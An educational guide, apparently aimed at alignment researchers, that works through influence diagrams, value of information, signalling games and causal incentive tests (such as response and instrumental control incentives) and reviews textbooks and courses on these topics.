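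A forecast can be better than a coin toss and still be worth nothing. If the forecast is right with probability a, then when it predicts rain, taking the umbrella contributes 21a + 14(1 − a) to expected utility and leaving it contributes 70(1 − a). Taking it is better only if a is above 8/11, or about 73%. Above that level the forecast is worth 77a − 56, which is 5.6 at 80% accuracy and 21 at 100%. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast was. As in the gardener example when water is free, the value falls to zero although the graph is unchanged.

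The value of information also depends on what the agent already observes. In *The Value of Information and Control*, the next section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe an agent that sees a weather forecast with three possible values and has an expected utility of 77. Knowing the weather perfectly would add only 14. Information never has negative value here, because a single agent can always ignore it.

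A short Python function does the whole calculation:

```python
P = {"rain": 0.3, "dry": 0.7}
U = {("take", "rain"): 70, ("take", "dry"): 20,
     ("leave", "rain"): 0, ("leave", "dry"): 100}

def value(a):
    return sum(max(sum(P[w] * (a if w == f else 1 - a) * U[act, w]
                       for w in P)
                   for act in ("take", "leave"))
               for f in P)
```

`value(0.5)` gives 70, because a forecast that is right half the time carries no information. `value(0.8)` gives 75.6 and `value(1)` gives 91.

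### Larger diagrams

That function first sums over the weather, which the agent can't see, then picks the best action for each forecast, which the agent can see, and finally sums over the forecasts. Picking the best action for each kind of weather before summing would give 91, the answer for an agent with perfect information. A common mistake in coding influence diagrams is to pick the best action separately for each value of a variable the agent doesn't see.

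Variable elimination is the same procedure for diagrams with more nodes. It starts with one table for each conditional probability and one for the utility. Poole and Mackworth set out the steps:

1. Drop every variable that has no directed path to the utility.
2. Take each chance variable that no decision observes, multiply the tables that contain it, and sum over its values.
3. Take the last decision. For every combination of things the agent then knows, keep the best action and its value.
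4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no decisions are left, then sum over whatever remains.

In the umbrella problem, step 2 produces the four numbers in the "Take" and "Leave" columns, step 3 keeps 19.6 and 56, and step 4 adds them.

In their larger example, an agent may hear a report that people are leaving a building. The report isn't conclusive, because someone may have tampered with the fire alarm. The agent can check for smoke before deciding whether to call the fire department. Checking lowers utility by 20, calling lowers it by 200, and not calling when there is a fire lowers it by 5,000. There are nine variables with two values each, so the full joint table has 512 entries. With four possible rules for checking and 256 for calling, there are 1,024 policies. Variable elimination never needs a table of more than 32 entries, because it handles at most five variables at a time. The best policy,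 which includes checking for smoke when there has been a report, has an expected utility of −22.6.

The method requires a fixed order of decisions and an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. Both conditions hold automatically when there is only one decision, which is the case Everitt and colleagues' incentive results cover.

### When the arrows aren't causal

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal, so the umbrella diagram also works with the arrow between weather and forecast reversed. The probability of a rain forecast is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The probability of rain is 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, after a rain forecast and 0.06/0.62, about 0.10, after a dry forecast. Reversing the arrow does not change the joint probabilities, the best policy or the expected utility of 75.6.

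Now suppose a prankster makes the forecast predict rain every day without the agent knowing, so the agent always takes the umbrella. With the arrow from weather to forecast, the probability of rain stays at 0.3, and the agent's expected utility is 35. With the arrow reversed, the intervention wrongly raises the probability of rain to 0.63 and the expected utility to 51.6. An agent that knew about the prank before it chose its policy would ignore the forecast and expect 70. Incentive analysis needs causal arrows because questions about tampering with an agent's inputs have this form.

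*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) approaches causality through decision analysis. Shachter and Heckerman call a variable unresponsive to a decision if its value would be the same whatever the agent decided. They call an influence diagram causal if it meets two conditions. First, a variable must be unresponsive to a decision if no directed path leads from the decision to the variable. Second, if every directed path from the decision to the variable passes through some set of variables, the decision must be unable to affect the variable without changing something in that set.

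This is a weaker requirement than the one in the alignment papers, where every arrow is causal. Both versions of the umbrella diagram meet it, since taking an umbrella affects neither the weather nor the forecast. The difference between them matters only when someone can also set the forecast. Shachter and Heckerman would represent that as another decision, do(forecast), with the options "rain", "dry" and "idle", where "idle" leaves the forecast alone. They warn that clean interventions of this kind are a strong assumption. For example, a software upgrade meant only to fix bugs can also introduce new ones.

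The value of control, which is the gain from turning a chance variable into a decision, also needs care. If the agent could choose the weather, it would pick dry weather and leave the umbrella at home, for a utility of 100, so control of the weather is worth 30. Yet the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the weather, because taking the umbrella doesn't affect it. Carey and colleagues make this objection to an earlier definition of incentives based on the value of control. Under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no means of doing so.

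Koller and Friedman cover causality and influence diagrams in separate chapters and leave the reader to combine them. Carey and colleagues combine the two formally with structural causal influence models.

### Is the course worth it?

Stanford Online's *Probabilistic Graphical Models Specialization*, which Koller teaches on Coursera, has three courses: Representation (67 hours), Inference (38 hours) and Learning (66 hours). The last two take 104 hours in total and cover the two parts of the book least needed for incentive analysis.

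Coursera's *Probabilistic Graphical Models 1* teaches decision theory in the sixth of its seven modules, "Decision Making", which covers expected utility, influence diagrams and the value of information. No module is about interventions or counterfactuals, so the course can't replace a book on causality.

Coursera estimates that the decision module takes 22 hours, 20 of them for a single programming assignment. The three videos last 61 minutes in total, and the two quizzes take about an hour. Across the course, four programming assignments account for 51 of the estimated 67 hours, though a fluent programmer may well be faster.

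The assignments are both the best reason to take the course and the main reason to avoid it. One Coursera reviewer of the specialization said most of the learning happened in the assignments, but complained that they require MATLAB or its free equivalent, Octave. The same reviewer thought the third course's assignments were too hard to do alone, since Stanford had set them for groups. Another reviewer, in 2023, found the first course's assignments fairly easy but buggy and difficult to submit. That course's average rating is an encouraging 4.6 out of 5 from about 1,440 reviews, though the ratings come only from people who chose to leave one and don't measure what anyone learned.

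Spending 20 hours on an Octave assignment is hard to justify for someone who works in Python. The videos on maximum expected utility and the value of perfect information total 43 minutes and are a good choice for anyone who prefers lectures. Full access requires payment, a free trial or financial aid, although Coursera offers some courses free without a certificate.

### Cheaper ways to the same material

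Poole and Mackworth's two sections are probably the best place to start. They are free, they work through the umbrella and fire alarm problems with all the numbers, and they define the value of information as the difference between two diagrams. The University of Waterloo's *Lecture 17 on Decision Network 2* also explains the umbrella problem, solving it first by listing every policy and then by variable elimination. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* is a free chapter with a wider range of example diagrams.

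*Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) is a better choice for people who like to read code. The printed book costs $95, but the PDF is free. Chapter 6, *Simple Decisions*, has short programs in Julia that solve a decision network and compute the value of information. The solver tries every combination of decisions and keeps the best, which is fast enough for small diagrams. The rest of the book is mostly about sequential problems, and a reinforcement learning researcher will already know much of it.

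The chapter's umbrella example, which uses different numbers, is a useful exercise. The probability of rain is 0.9 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a forecast of sun. The utilities are −0.1 for rain with an umbrella, −1 for rain without one, 0.9 for sun with an umbrella and 1 for sun without one. The printed solution considers only the forecast of rain, where taking the umbrella gives 0 and leaving it gives −0.8. After a forecast of sun, taking it gives 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.70 and leaving it gives 0.60. The agent should take the umbrella either way, so this forecast is worth nothing. The example gives the probability of the weather given each forecast, which is enough to choose an action. Working out what happens if someone fakes the forecast would also require the probability of each forecast given the weather.

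Many machine learning researchers already own *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its chapter "Making Simple Decisions" has about nine pages on decision networks and the value of information, and a short section two chapters earlier covers causal networks. Chapter numbers differ between printings, so it's best to look for the chapter by title. The fourth edition also has a new chapter on multiagent decision making, according to Pearson's page for the book.

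| Resource | Access | What to use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth | Free online | Sections 12.3 and 12.4 | Two long web pages |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Free PDF | Sections 6.4 to 6.6 | About 7 pages, with code |
| Russell and Norvig | Paid | "Decision Networks" and "The Value of Information" | About 9 pages |
| Koller and Friedman | Paid | Parts of chapters 22 and 23 | 21 pages |
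| Koller's first course | Paid, free trial or financial aid | Two videos from module 6 | 43 minutes |

### The case for the long route

In *Book Review* (2011), a journal review of Koller and Friedman's textbook, Simon Parsons thought no earlier book on the subject came close to it. Parsons admired the way it turns a huge amount of material into a coherent story. The one problem was its size. Parsons expected most readers to struggle to find the parts they need, even with the guide, but thought that at worst they would read more than they had to. That extra reading matters little for somebody entering the field of graphical models, but much more for a researcher who wants to analyse a training setup next month.

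One better reason to go further into the book is to learn how to prove things about graphs. Incentive papers typically show that a criterion is sound (if the graph fails the test, no choice of numbers produces the incentive) and complete (if the graph passes, some choice does). Section 3.3.2 covers soundness and completeness for d-separation in about two pages, and is a good example for anyone who hopes to find new criteria. The chapter's exercises are also useful, and the book's website has solutions to some of them.

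Studying inference algorithms is harder to justify. Knowing them helps when a library is slow or returns a number that looks wrong, but the 14 pages on variable elimination (sections 9.2 and 9.3) should be enough for that. The incentive definitions and criteria in Carey and colleagues rely on structural equations, policies, directed paths and d-separation, and don't need approximate inference or a model learned from data. Approximate inference is useful elsewhere in machine learning, but that is a separate reason to study it.

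Section 23.5.3, an exception among the advanced sections, has nine pages on strategic relevance, or whether the best rule for one decision depends on the rule chosen for another. A reader with a single-decision diagram can skip it, but the question is unavoidable with several agents. Koller and Brian Milch use the same idea in their multi-agent influence diagrams.

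## Which game theory text or course fits this work?

Five chapters of *Essentials of Game Theory* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2008), an 88-page introduction, cover nearly all the game theory that causal games use. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001), a nine-page symposium paper, then shows how to represent a game as a diagram. The larger textbooks are mainly useful for solved exercises and for a fuller account of what agents believe when something unexpected happens.

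The game below uses most of that theory, so it also serves as a test of whether a book covers enough.

### Birds in the garden

Grass is newly sown with probability 0.4. A gardener knows whether it is new and decides whether to run the sprinkler. The gardener gets 3 for watering new grass and −1 for watering old grass, and loses 4 if birds come to new grass, because they eat the seed. The birds see whether the sprinkler is on but not whether the grass is new. They get 1 for coming to new grass, −1 for coming to old grass and 0 for staying away.

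Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information, because one side doesn't know a fact that affects the payoffs. It is also a signalling game, like the hiring example, because the informed side moves first and its move may reveal what it knows.

The extensive form of a game is a tree with a branch for every possible move. Each branch below ends with the gardener's utility, followed by the birds'.

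```
Grass
├─ new (0.4): gardener
│   ├─ on:  birds [A]
│   │    ├─ come   −1,  1
│   │    └─ stay    3,  0
│   └─ off: birds [B]
│        ├─ come   −4,  1
│        └─ stay    0,  0
└─ old (0.6): gardener
    ├─ on:  birds [A]
    │    ├─ come   −1, −1
    │    └─ stay   −1,  0
    └─ off: birds [B]
         ├─ come    0, −1
         └─ stay    0,  0
```

The birds move at four points in the tree, but they can't tell the two points marked A apart, or the two marked B. Each pair is an information set, and an agent must follow the same rule at every point in an information set.

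Watering old grass costs the gardener 1 whatever the birds do, so the gardener never does it. That leaves three possibilities for new grass.

- The gardener always waters it. A running sprinkler then means new grass, so the birds come and the gardener gets 3 − 4 = −1. With the sprinkler off, the birds would take the grass for old and stay away, and the gardener would get 0. The gardener therefore prefers not to water. Separation, where the informed agent acts differently in the two cases, fails.
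- The gardener waters it with some probability q between 0 and 1. A running sprinkler still means new grass, so watering still gives −1. When the sprinkler is off, the probability of new grass is 0.4(1 − q)/(1 − 0.4q), which is below 0.4, so the birds stay away. Not watering gives 0, and again the gardener prefers it.
- The gardener never waters it. The sprinkler is always off and carries no information. The birds would expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from coming, so they stay away and the gardener gets 0. If the birds would come to a running sprinkler with probability b, watering new grass would give 3 − 4b. That is no improvement as long as b is at least 3/4.

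So in every equilibrium nobody waters, the birds stay away and both sides get 0. Nobody waters the new grass because doing so would reveal that it is new.

The game's normal form is a table of complete policies, which most textbooks call "strategies". Each side has four deterministic policies, and the entries are expected utilities, again with the gardener's first.

| Gardener waters | Birds always come | Come only if on | Come only if off | Never come |
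|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grass | −1, −0.2 | −1, −0.2 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| New grass only | −0.4, −0.2 | −0.4, 0.4 | 1.2, −0.6 | 1.2, 0 |
| Old grass only | −2.2, −0.2 | −0.6, −0.6 | −2.2, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| No grass | −1.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 | −1.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium among the sixteen cells is the one where the gardener waters nothing and the birds come only if the sprinkler is on. The bottom-right cell has the same payoffs, but there the gardener could get 1.2 by switching to watering new grass.

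### Lotteries, threats and beliefs

An agent can randomise with one lottery over complete policies, held at the start (a mixed policy), or with a separate lottery at each information set (a behavioural policy). The difference doesn't matter for the gardener and the birds, but it can matter for an agent that forgets. Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions, and by the second it can't remember its first turn. It must turn the same way both times but be unpredictable. With a mixed policy, it can go left twice or right twice with equal probability. If it tosses a fair coin at each junction instead, its turns match only half the time.

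Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies for any finite game. Hammond and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't extend to behavioural policies, which causal games normally use, unless every agent remembers everything it has seen and done or a somewhat weaker condition holds. Most readers can ignore the cases where the guarantee fails, but they probably matter to anyone modelling a system that acts in separate sessions without shared memory. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) covers such cases.

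Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first moves either quickly, which may break things, or slowly, which won't. The second sees this choice and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair breakages but may obstruct the first robot. In one equilibrium, the second robot patrols whatever happens, so the first moves quickly. But if the first robot moved slowly, patrolling would give the second a payoff of 5 instead of 6. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out this equilibrium by requiring an equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand alone, so the second robot must patrol only if the first moves quickly.

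Subgame perfection doesn't restrict the birds' choices, because each of their information sets spans both halves of the tree and so no smaller part of the tree is a subgame. The equilibrium depends on what the birds believe about the grass when the sprinkler is running. That never happens in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the probability that the grass is new. The birds are willing to come only if they put this probability at one half or more. That belief is easy to defend here, since watering old grass always loses money and only a gardener with new grass could gain by watering.

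In the hiring game, the beliefs are more open to dispute. The equilibrium in which everybody goes to university requires the firm to be willing to turn away a non-graduate, although it never meets one. The firm is willing only if it thinks a non-graduate has at most a one-third chance of being hard-working.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium makes such beliefs part of the solution. Every agent must act optimally given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Sequential equilibrium also requires beliefs about unexpected events to be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as agents' mistakes become ever rarer. This is the one topic for which the causal games papers are a poor substitute for a textbook. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) treats beliefs as implicit in the probabilities that the policies produce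 and doesn't discuss them further, but those probabilities don't determine what the birds should believe about a sprinkler that is never on.

### What the diagram shows

The same game has five nodes when drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram. Round brackets mark the chance node, square brackets the decisions and diamonds the utilities.

```
(Grass) ──→ [Sprinkler] ──→ [Birds]

◇ Gardener's utility  ←──  Grass, Sprinkler, Birds
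◇ Birds' utility      ←──  Grass, Birds
```

This graph is the same as the hiring game's except for its labels, which is hard to see from the two trees. As in that game, the second agent can't observe the chance node, so no arrow connects them. Hammond and colleagues point to another missing arrow, which here would run from the sprinkler to the birds' utility and is missing because the birds don't care about the water itself. A reader with only the tree would have to compare the payoffs at the ends of its branches to learn this.

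The larger gain is that one can read strategic relevance off the diagram. Koller and Milch's graphical test for it, s-reachability, is an exercise in d-separation. To find out whether the gardener's rule is relevant to the birds:

1. Add a new parent to the sprinkler node, standing for the gardener's rule.
2. Treat the birds' decision and everything they observe as known. They observe only the sprinkler.
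3. Look for an open path from the new parent to the birds' utility.

The path rule → sprinkler ← grass → birds' utility has a collider at the sprinkler, so observing the sprinkler opens the path. The birds see what the gardener did, but they need to know the gardener's rule to work out what that implies about the grass. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game in which one player sees a card and the other sees only the first player's bet.

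The birds' rule is also relevant to the gardener, because it affects the gardener's utility through a decision the gardener can't observe in advance. Each rule depends on the other, so neither can be worked out first, and the solution above required trying policies for the gardener and checking each against the birds' response.

Small changes to the arrows alter this, and the payoffs with it.

| Arrows | Can one solve the birds' decision first? | Outcome | Gardener | Birds |
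|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | No | Nobody waters, birds stay away | 0 | 0 |
| Remove sprinkler → birds | Yes | Gardener waters new grass, birds stay away | 1.2 | 0 |
| Add grass → birds | Yes | Gardener waters new grass, birds come to it | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In the umbrella problem, information could never hurt because a single agent can ignore it. Here, letting the birds see the sprinkler lowers the gardener's expected utility by 1.2 and doesn't help the birds. The gardener would do better to install a timer that waters all grass, old and new, which gives an expected utility of 0.6, but only if the birds know about the timer when they choose their policy (a pre-policy intervention).

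The diagram can also reveal parts of a game that can be solved separately, even when the tree doesn't. Suppose the birds want damp soil and don't care how old the grass is. Only the payoffs in the tree change, so it still has no smaller part that stands alone. In the diagram, an arrow from the sprinkler to the birds' utility replaces the one from the grass. This removes the path that made the gardener's rule relevant, so one can solve the birds' decision by itself. Hammond and colleagues show this with a firm that cares only about whether workers have degrees. As a result, subgame perfection can rule out more empty threats in a diagram than in the matching tree.

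Koller and Milch wanted these properties mainly for speed. In their test case, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each sees only what stands immediately to the north. With four landowners, the tree has 6,561 endings and the normal form has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ cells. They solved a version with 34 landowners in an hour and 21 minutes by splitting the game along its relevance graph, which records what other decisions each decision depends on. Safety papers rarely have so many agents, so the relevance graph is more useful to a learner as a guide to reasoning than as a way to save computing time. In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Milch and Koller try to save computation in another way, by finding observations that an agent can safely ignore.

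The diagram is less suited than a tree to games where one move ends the game and another leads to five more rounds. A tree shows this directly, while a simple diagram needs a value for every decision in every case and can end up much larger than the tree. S-reachability is also limited, because like the other graphical criteria it shows only that some choice of numbers would make one decision relevant to another.

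*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) is the full, 41-page journal version, but the 2001 paper is free and enough for the five tasks. In the 2001 paper's relevance graph, an arrow runs from a decision to the decisions it relies on. The 2003 paper reverses the arrows, which can confuse anyone who reads both. Hammond and colleagues use the 2001 convention in their 2021 paper and the 2003 convention in their 2023 paper.

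### Textbooks

Leyton-Brown and Shoham wrote *Essentials of Game Theory* to explain the basics in under 100 pages (*Book announcements*, 2008). The useful chapters are 1 and 2, on the normal form and Nash equilibrium; 4 and 5, on game trees with and without perfect information; and 7, on Bayesian games, where agents are uncertain about the payoffs. Chapter 5 also introduces sequential equilibrium. Readers can skip chapters 3, on further solution concepts, 6, on repeated and stochastic games, and 8, on coalitions. The book has few worked examples and no exercises, so it is a poor choice on its own.

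Leyton-Brown and Shoham excerpted *Essentials* from *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2008), a 504-page textbook for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. The hardback costs $85, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown also offer a free PDF, which makes it cheaper than *Essentials*. Chapters 3 and 5 and section 6.3 cover the same ground as the recommended parts of *Essentials*, with proofs. Section 6.5, on compact ways of writing games, includes a short introduction to multi-agent influence diagrams. Few game theory textbooks mention these diagrams, so those pages are good preparation for Koller and Milch. Much of the rest of the book covers auctions, voting, distributed problem solving and logic, which aren't needed here.

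Giacomo Bonanno's *Game Theory* is probably the best choice for practice. It is a free textbook of about 600 pages, and its exercises come with full solutions. A reader who has worked through *Essentials* can go directly to the exercises in chapters 4, 6 and 7, then to chapter 11, which introduces equilibria with explicit beliefs. Bonanno spends a long time on games where payoffs are only rankings before introducing probabilities. A reinforcement learning researcher, who is used to expected reward, can move through that part quickly.

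The three standard economics texts are harder to justify for this purpose:

- *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) is precise, compact and free from the authors' websites. Chapters 11 and 12 are a good place to look up exact definitions of behavioural strategies and sequential equilibrium. The book is for graduate students and moves from definition to theorem with little hand-holding.
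- *Game Theory* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) is the book that Koller and Milch cite for the subject as a whole. Chapter 8 has a long treatment of perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium, which is useful to someone whose result depends on beliefs after unexpected moves. Most of its applications are economic.
- *Game Theory* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) has about a thousand pages and a great many exercises. Chapter 6, on behavioural strategies and when they can replace mixed ones, is the most relevant to agents with imperfect memory.

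*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) will look most familiar to machine learning researchers. It starts from normal-form games, adds states to get stochastic games, then adds partial observation, and defines equilibria for these models. It includes a small dictionary of matching terms in reinforcement learning and game theory. But it has no chapter on game trees, and its main subject is how agents learn, whereas causal games usually start from agents that already play an equilibrium. It's a good second book for someone who wants to train the gardener and the birds and see whether they reach the equilibrium.

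| Book | Length and access | Level | Exercises | Parts for the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leyton-Brown and Shoham, *Essentials* | 88 pages, paid or through a university library | Introductory, rigorous | None | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| Shoham and Leyton-Brown, *Multiagent Systems* | 504 pages, free PDF | Advanced undergraduate | Online | 3, 5, 6.3, 6.5 |
| Bonanno | About 600 pages, free | Undergraduate | Many, with full solutions | 4, 6, 7, 11 |
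| Osborne and Rubinstein | About 370 pages, free | Graduate | In each main chapter | 11 and 12, for reference |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | About 600 pages, paid | Graduate | At the ends of chapters | 8, for reference |
| Maschler and colleagues | About 1,000 pages, paid | Advanced undergraduate and graduate | At the ends of chapters | 6, for reference |
| Albrecht and colleagues | About 400 pages, free PDF | Graduate, machine learning | Code online | 3 and 4, as a supplement |

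Of these books, only *Multiagent Systems* teaches the reader to draw a game as an influence diagram (in section 6.5), and none teaches what happens when someone intervenes on the diagram. The books prepare a reader for the fourth task, finding equilibria, while Koller and Milch cover the graphs.

### The Stanford and British Columbia course

*Game Theory* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham), a Coursera course from Stanford and the University of British Columbia, follows the structure of *Essentials*. *Game Theory I* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham), the course's own page, recommends the book as background reading. The course requires little more than conditional probability and the ability to take a derivative. Its 15 assignments, and the short ungraded quizzes after some of the videos, make up for the book's main problem, a lack of exercises.

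A learner can skip the modules on further solution concepts, repeated games and coalitions, as well as the final exam. The remaining modules, on the normal form, mixed strategies, game trees and Bayesian games, contain 34 of the 52 videos and eight of the assignments. Coursera estimates that the whole course takes two weeks at ten hours a week. *Essential MOOC Courses In Business For October* (Schmitt, 2014) listed it at nine weeks of five to seven hours, so the current estimate may be too low for anyone who does all the problems.

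The syllabus includes subgame perfect equilibrium and Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but no equilibrium concept that specifies beliefs after an unexpected move, so a student could finish the course without knowing how to justify the birds' reaction to a running sprinkler. Chapter 5 of *Essentials* or chapter 11 of Bonanno covers the missing material and takes an evening or two.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's course

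The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, teaches game theory for a different purpose. Its *Introduction to Cooperative AI* is an eight-week online course that takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion group led by someone who works in the field. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August. It expects little prior knowledge, and past participants include an economics PhD student, a software engineer and a freelance journalist. Anyone can also study the curriculum alone. *How to Engage with the Curriculum* allows three to four hours for each of the eight sections and describes the material as in beta.

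The game theory unit, *Mixed Motive Settings*, covers situations in which agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, and has about two hours of required work. Participants list real examples, place cases such as a shared fishing lake on a scale from cooperative to competitive, and devise their own finer classification. They read Anthropic's account of having its model Claude run a small office shop, then work out what kind of setting Claude was in and how training it to do the job better might change its behaviour. They also read an argument that future AI agents may be more selfish than current ones.

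Textbooks rarely give this kind of practice. Their exercises usually supply the players and payoffs and have the reader find the equilibrium, while a safety researcher starts with a description of some system and has to decide who the players are and what they want. The later units also cover topics with no real counterpart in the books above, including complex systems, cooperative infrastructure and ways that work on cooperation could backfire. For someone who works alone, the discussion group may be as useful as the reading.

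But none of the unit's required exercises involves calculating an equilibrium. The exercise closest to the five tasks is optional and takes half an hour. In it, students write a situation such as the fishing lake as a Markov game (another name for a stochastic game), including what each agent can observe.

Most of the formal theory is in an appendix, *Intermediate Game Theory*, which lists selections from two textbooks and the word count of each.

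| Topic | Sections | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form games | Albrecht and colleagues, chapter 3 up to 3.3 | 1,800 |
| Game trees | *Multiagent Systems*, 5.1 up to 5.1.3 | 1,500 |
| Nash equilibrium and related concepts | *Multiagent Systems*, 3.3 up to 3.3.3 | 1,400 |
| | Albrecht and colleagues, chapter 4 to the end of 4.2, and 4.4 | 2,900 |
| Repeated games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.1 without 6.1.3 | 2,300 |
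| Stochastic games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.2 without 6.2.3 | 1,100 |
| | Albrecht and colleagues, 3.3 and 3.4 | 3,000 |

The selections come to 14,000 words, of which the 7,600 in the first four rows are the most useful for causal games. The reading list is efficient and both books are free, but it omits topics that matter for incentive analysis. The reading on game trees covers only perfect information and stops just before subgame perfect equilibrium. The list also leaves out Bayesian games and trees with hidden information. The section on partially observable stochastic games deals with hidden information in another form, but it doesn't teach how to solve a signalling game by hand. A reader who uses the appendix should add sections 5.1.3, 5.2 and 6.3 of *Multiagent Systems* before trying the gardener and the birds.

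## What do alignment researchers' own tutorials teach that the textbooks leave out?

The textbooks explain how to calculate what a piece of information is worth to an agent, but they leave out two topics that the Causal Incentives Working Group teaches. The first is how to tell from a diagram whether an AI system has an incentive to respond to something or to influence it. The second is what changes when the agents in a game learn of an intervention before they choose their policies. The five tasks require only a little of the group's material: two blog posts, a nine-page paper and about ten pages of a longer one. The explanations are mostly good, but there is very little practice material.

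### Four incentives and how to test for them

The tests come from *Agent Incentives*. In it, Everitt and colleagues proved that a well-known test for value of information is complete and gave a new test for value of control. They also introduced response incentives and instrumental control incentives, each with its own test.

Their grade predictor is the best example to learn from. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model's inputs include each applicant's school and gender but not their race.

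```
(Race) → (School) → (Education) → (Grade) → ◇ Accuracy
             │                                  ↑
             └──────→ [Prediction] ─────────────┘
                           ↑
                       (Gender)
```

The first step is to find which observations are useful. An observation is "requisite" if some path from it to the utility stays open given the decision and the agent's other observations.

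- For school, the known variables are the prediction and gender. The path school → education → grade → accuracy contains neither, so it is open and school is requisite.
- For gender, the known variables are the prediction and school. Knowing the prediction blocks gender → prediction → accuracy. The other path is gender → prediction ← school → education → grade → accuracy. The prediction is a collider there, so knowing it opens that part of the path, but knowing the school blocks the fork at school. No path is open, so gender isn't requisite.

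The second step is to delete the arrow from each non-requisite observation to the decision. Here that removes the arrow from gender to prediction. Everitt and colleagues call the result the minimal reduction, and two of the four tests use it.

| Incentive on X | Meaning | Graphical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X before deciding would raise the agent's expected utility | X isn't downstream of the decision. With an arrow from X to the decision added if there is none, X is requisite |
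| Response incentive | Every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Being able to set X would raise the agent's expected utility | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can raise its utility by influencing X | A directed path from the decision to the utility passes through X or ends at it |

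Applied to the grade predictor, the tests give these answers:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| School | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The row for race is the surprising one. Race is not an input to the predictor, and adding it would not improve the predictions, because the school is already an input. But race can still have a response incentive, because the path race → school → prediction remains after the reduction.

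### What "admits" means

A "yes" in that table means that some choice of numbers for the graph produces the incentive, and a "no" means that no choice does.

To see the incentive appear, suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. School 1 takes 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and school 2 takes everyone else. Students get a high grade 70% of the time at school 1 and 40% of the time at school 2. The predictor earns 1 for each correct prediction.

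Its best policy is to predict a high grade for school 1 and a low grade for school 2, which is right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 65% of the time. Without knowing the school, it would predict a high grade for everyone and be right 55% of the time, so observing the school is worth 0.10.

Changing each applicant's race while holding their background variables fixed would put at least 60% of applicants (80% minus 20%) in a different school and so change their predictions. Every optimal predictor therefore treats some applicants differently than it would if their race were different. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) call this "incentivised unfairness" in their conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*.

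If students from school 2 instead get high grades 60% of the time, the predictor does best by predicting a high grade for everyone. Knowing a student's school then doesn't improve its predictions, and race has no response incentive, even though the graph is the same.

Gender has no response incentive whatever numbers the diagram uses, but this result depends on the arrows being right. If gender affects which subjects a student takes, the diagram needs an arrow from gender to education. Gender then becomes requisite and gains a response incentive.

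The university can remove the response incentive on race by hiding the school from the predictor. That removes the edge school → prediction, which leaves no directed path from race to the prediction. With the original numbers, accuracy falls from 65% to 55%.

Removing the school from the predictor's inputs also opens the path race → school → education → grade → accuracy, so race now has value of information. Group A gets high grades 64% of the time and group B 46% of the time, and a predictor given race would be right 59% of the time. Any other input that reveals race, such as a postcode, could therefore restore the response incentive. Anyone who removes an observation should run all four tests again.

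We can also calculate the value of control in this example. If every applicant came from school 1, whose grades are easier to predict, accuracy would rise from 65% to 70%. But the prediction can't affect which school applicants attend, so school has no instrumental control incentive.

### Incentives to influence people

In the recommender from the first section, the user's later opinions pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, because they lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks.

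Defining this incentive exactly requires a counterfactual. Everitt and colleagues ask what the utility would be if the agent kept its decision but the variable took the value it would have had under another decision. In the earlier linear example, the post earned 8 clicks. With the same post but the opinion the user would have had without it, the total would be 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 = 2 clicks. The other 6 came from the agent's influence on the user's opinion.

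In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea without the notation. They imagine the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to the agent's utility.

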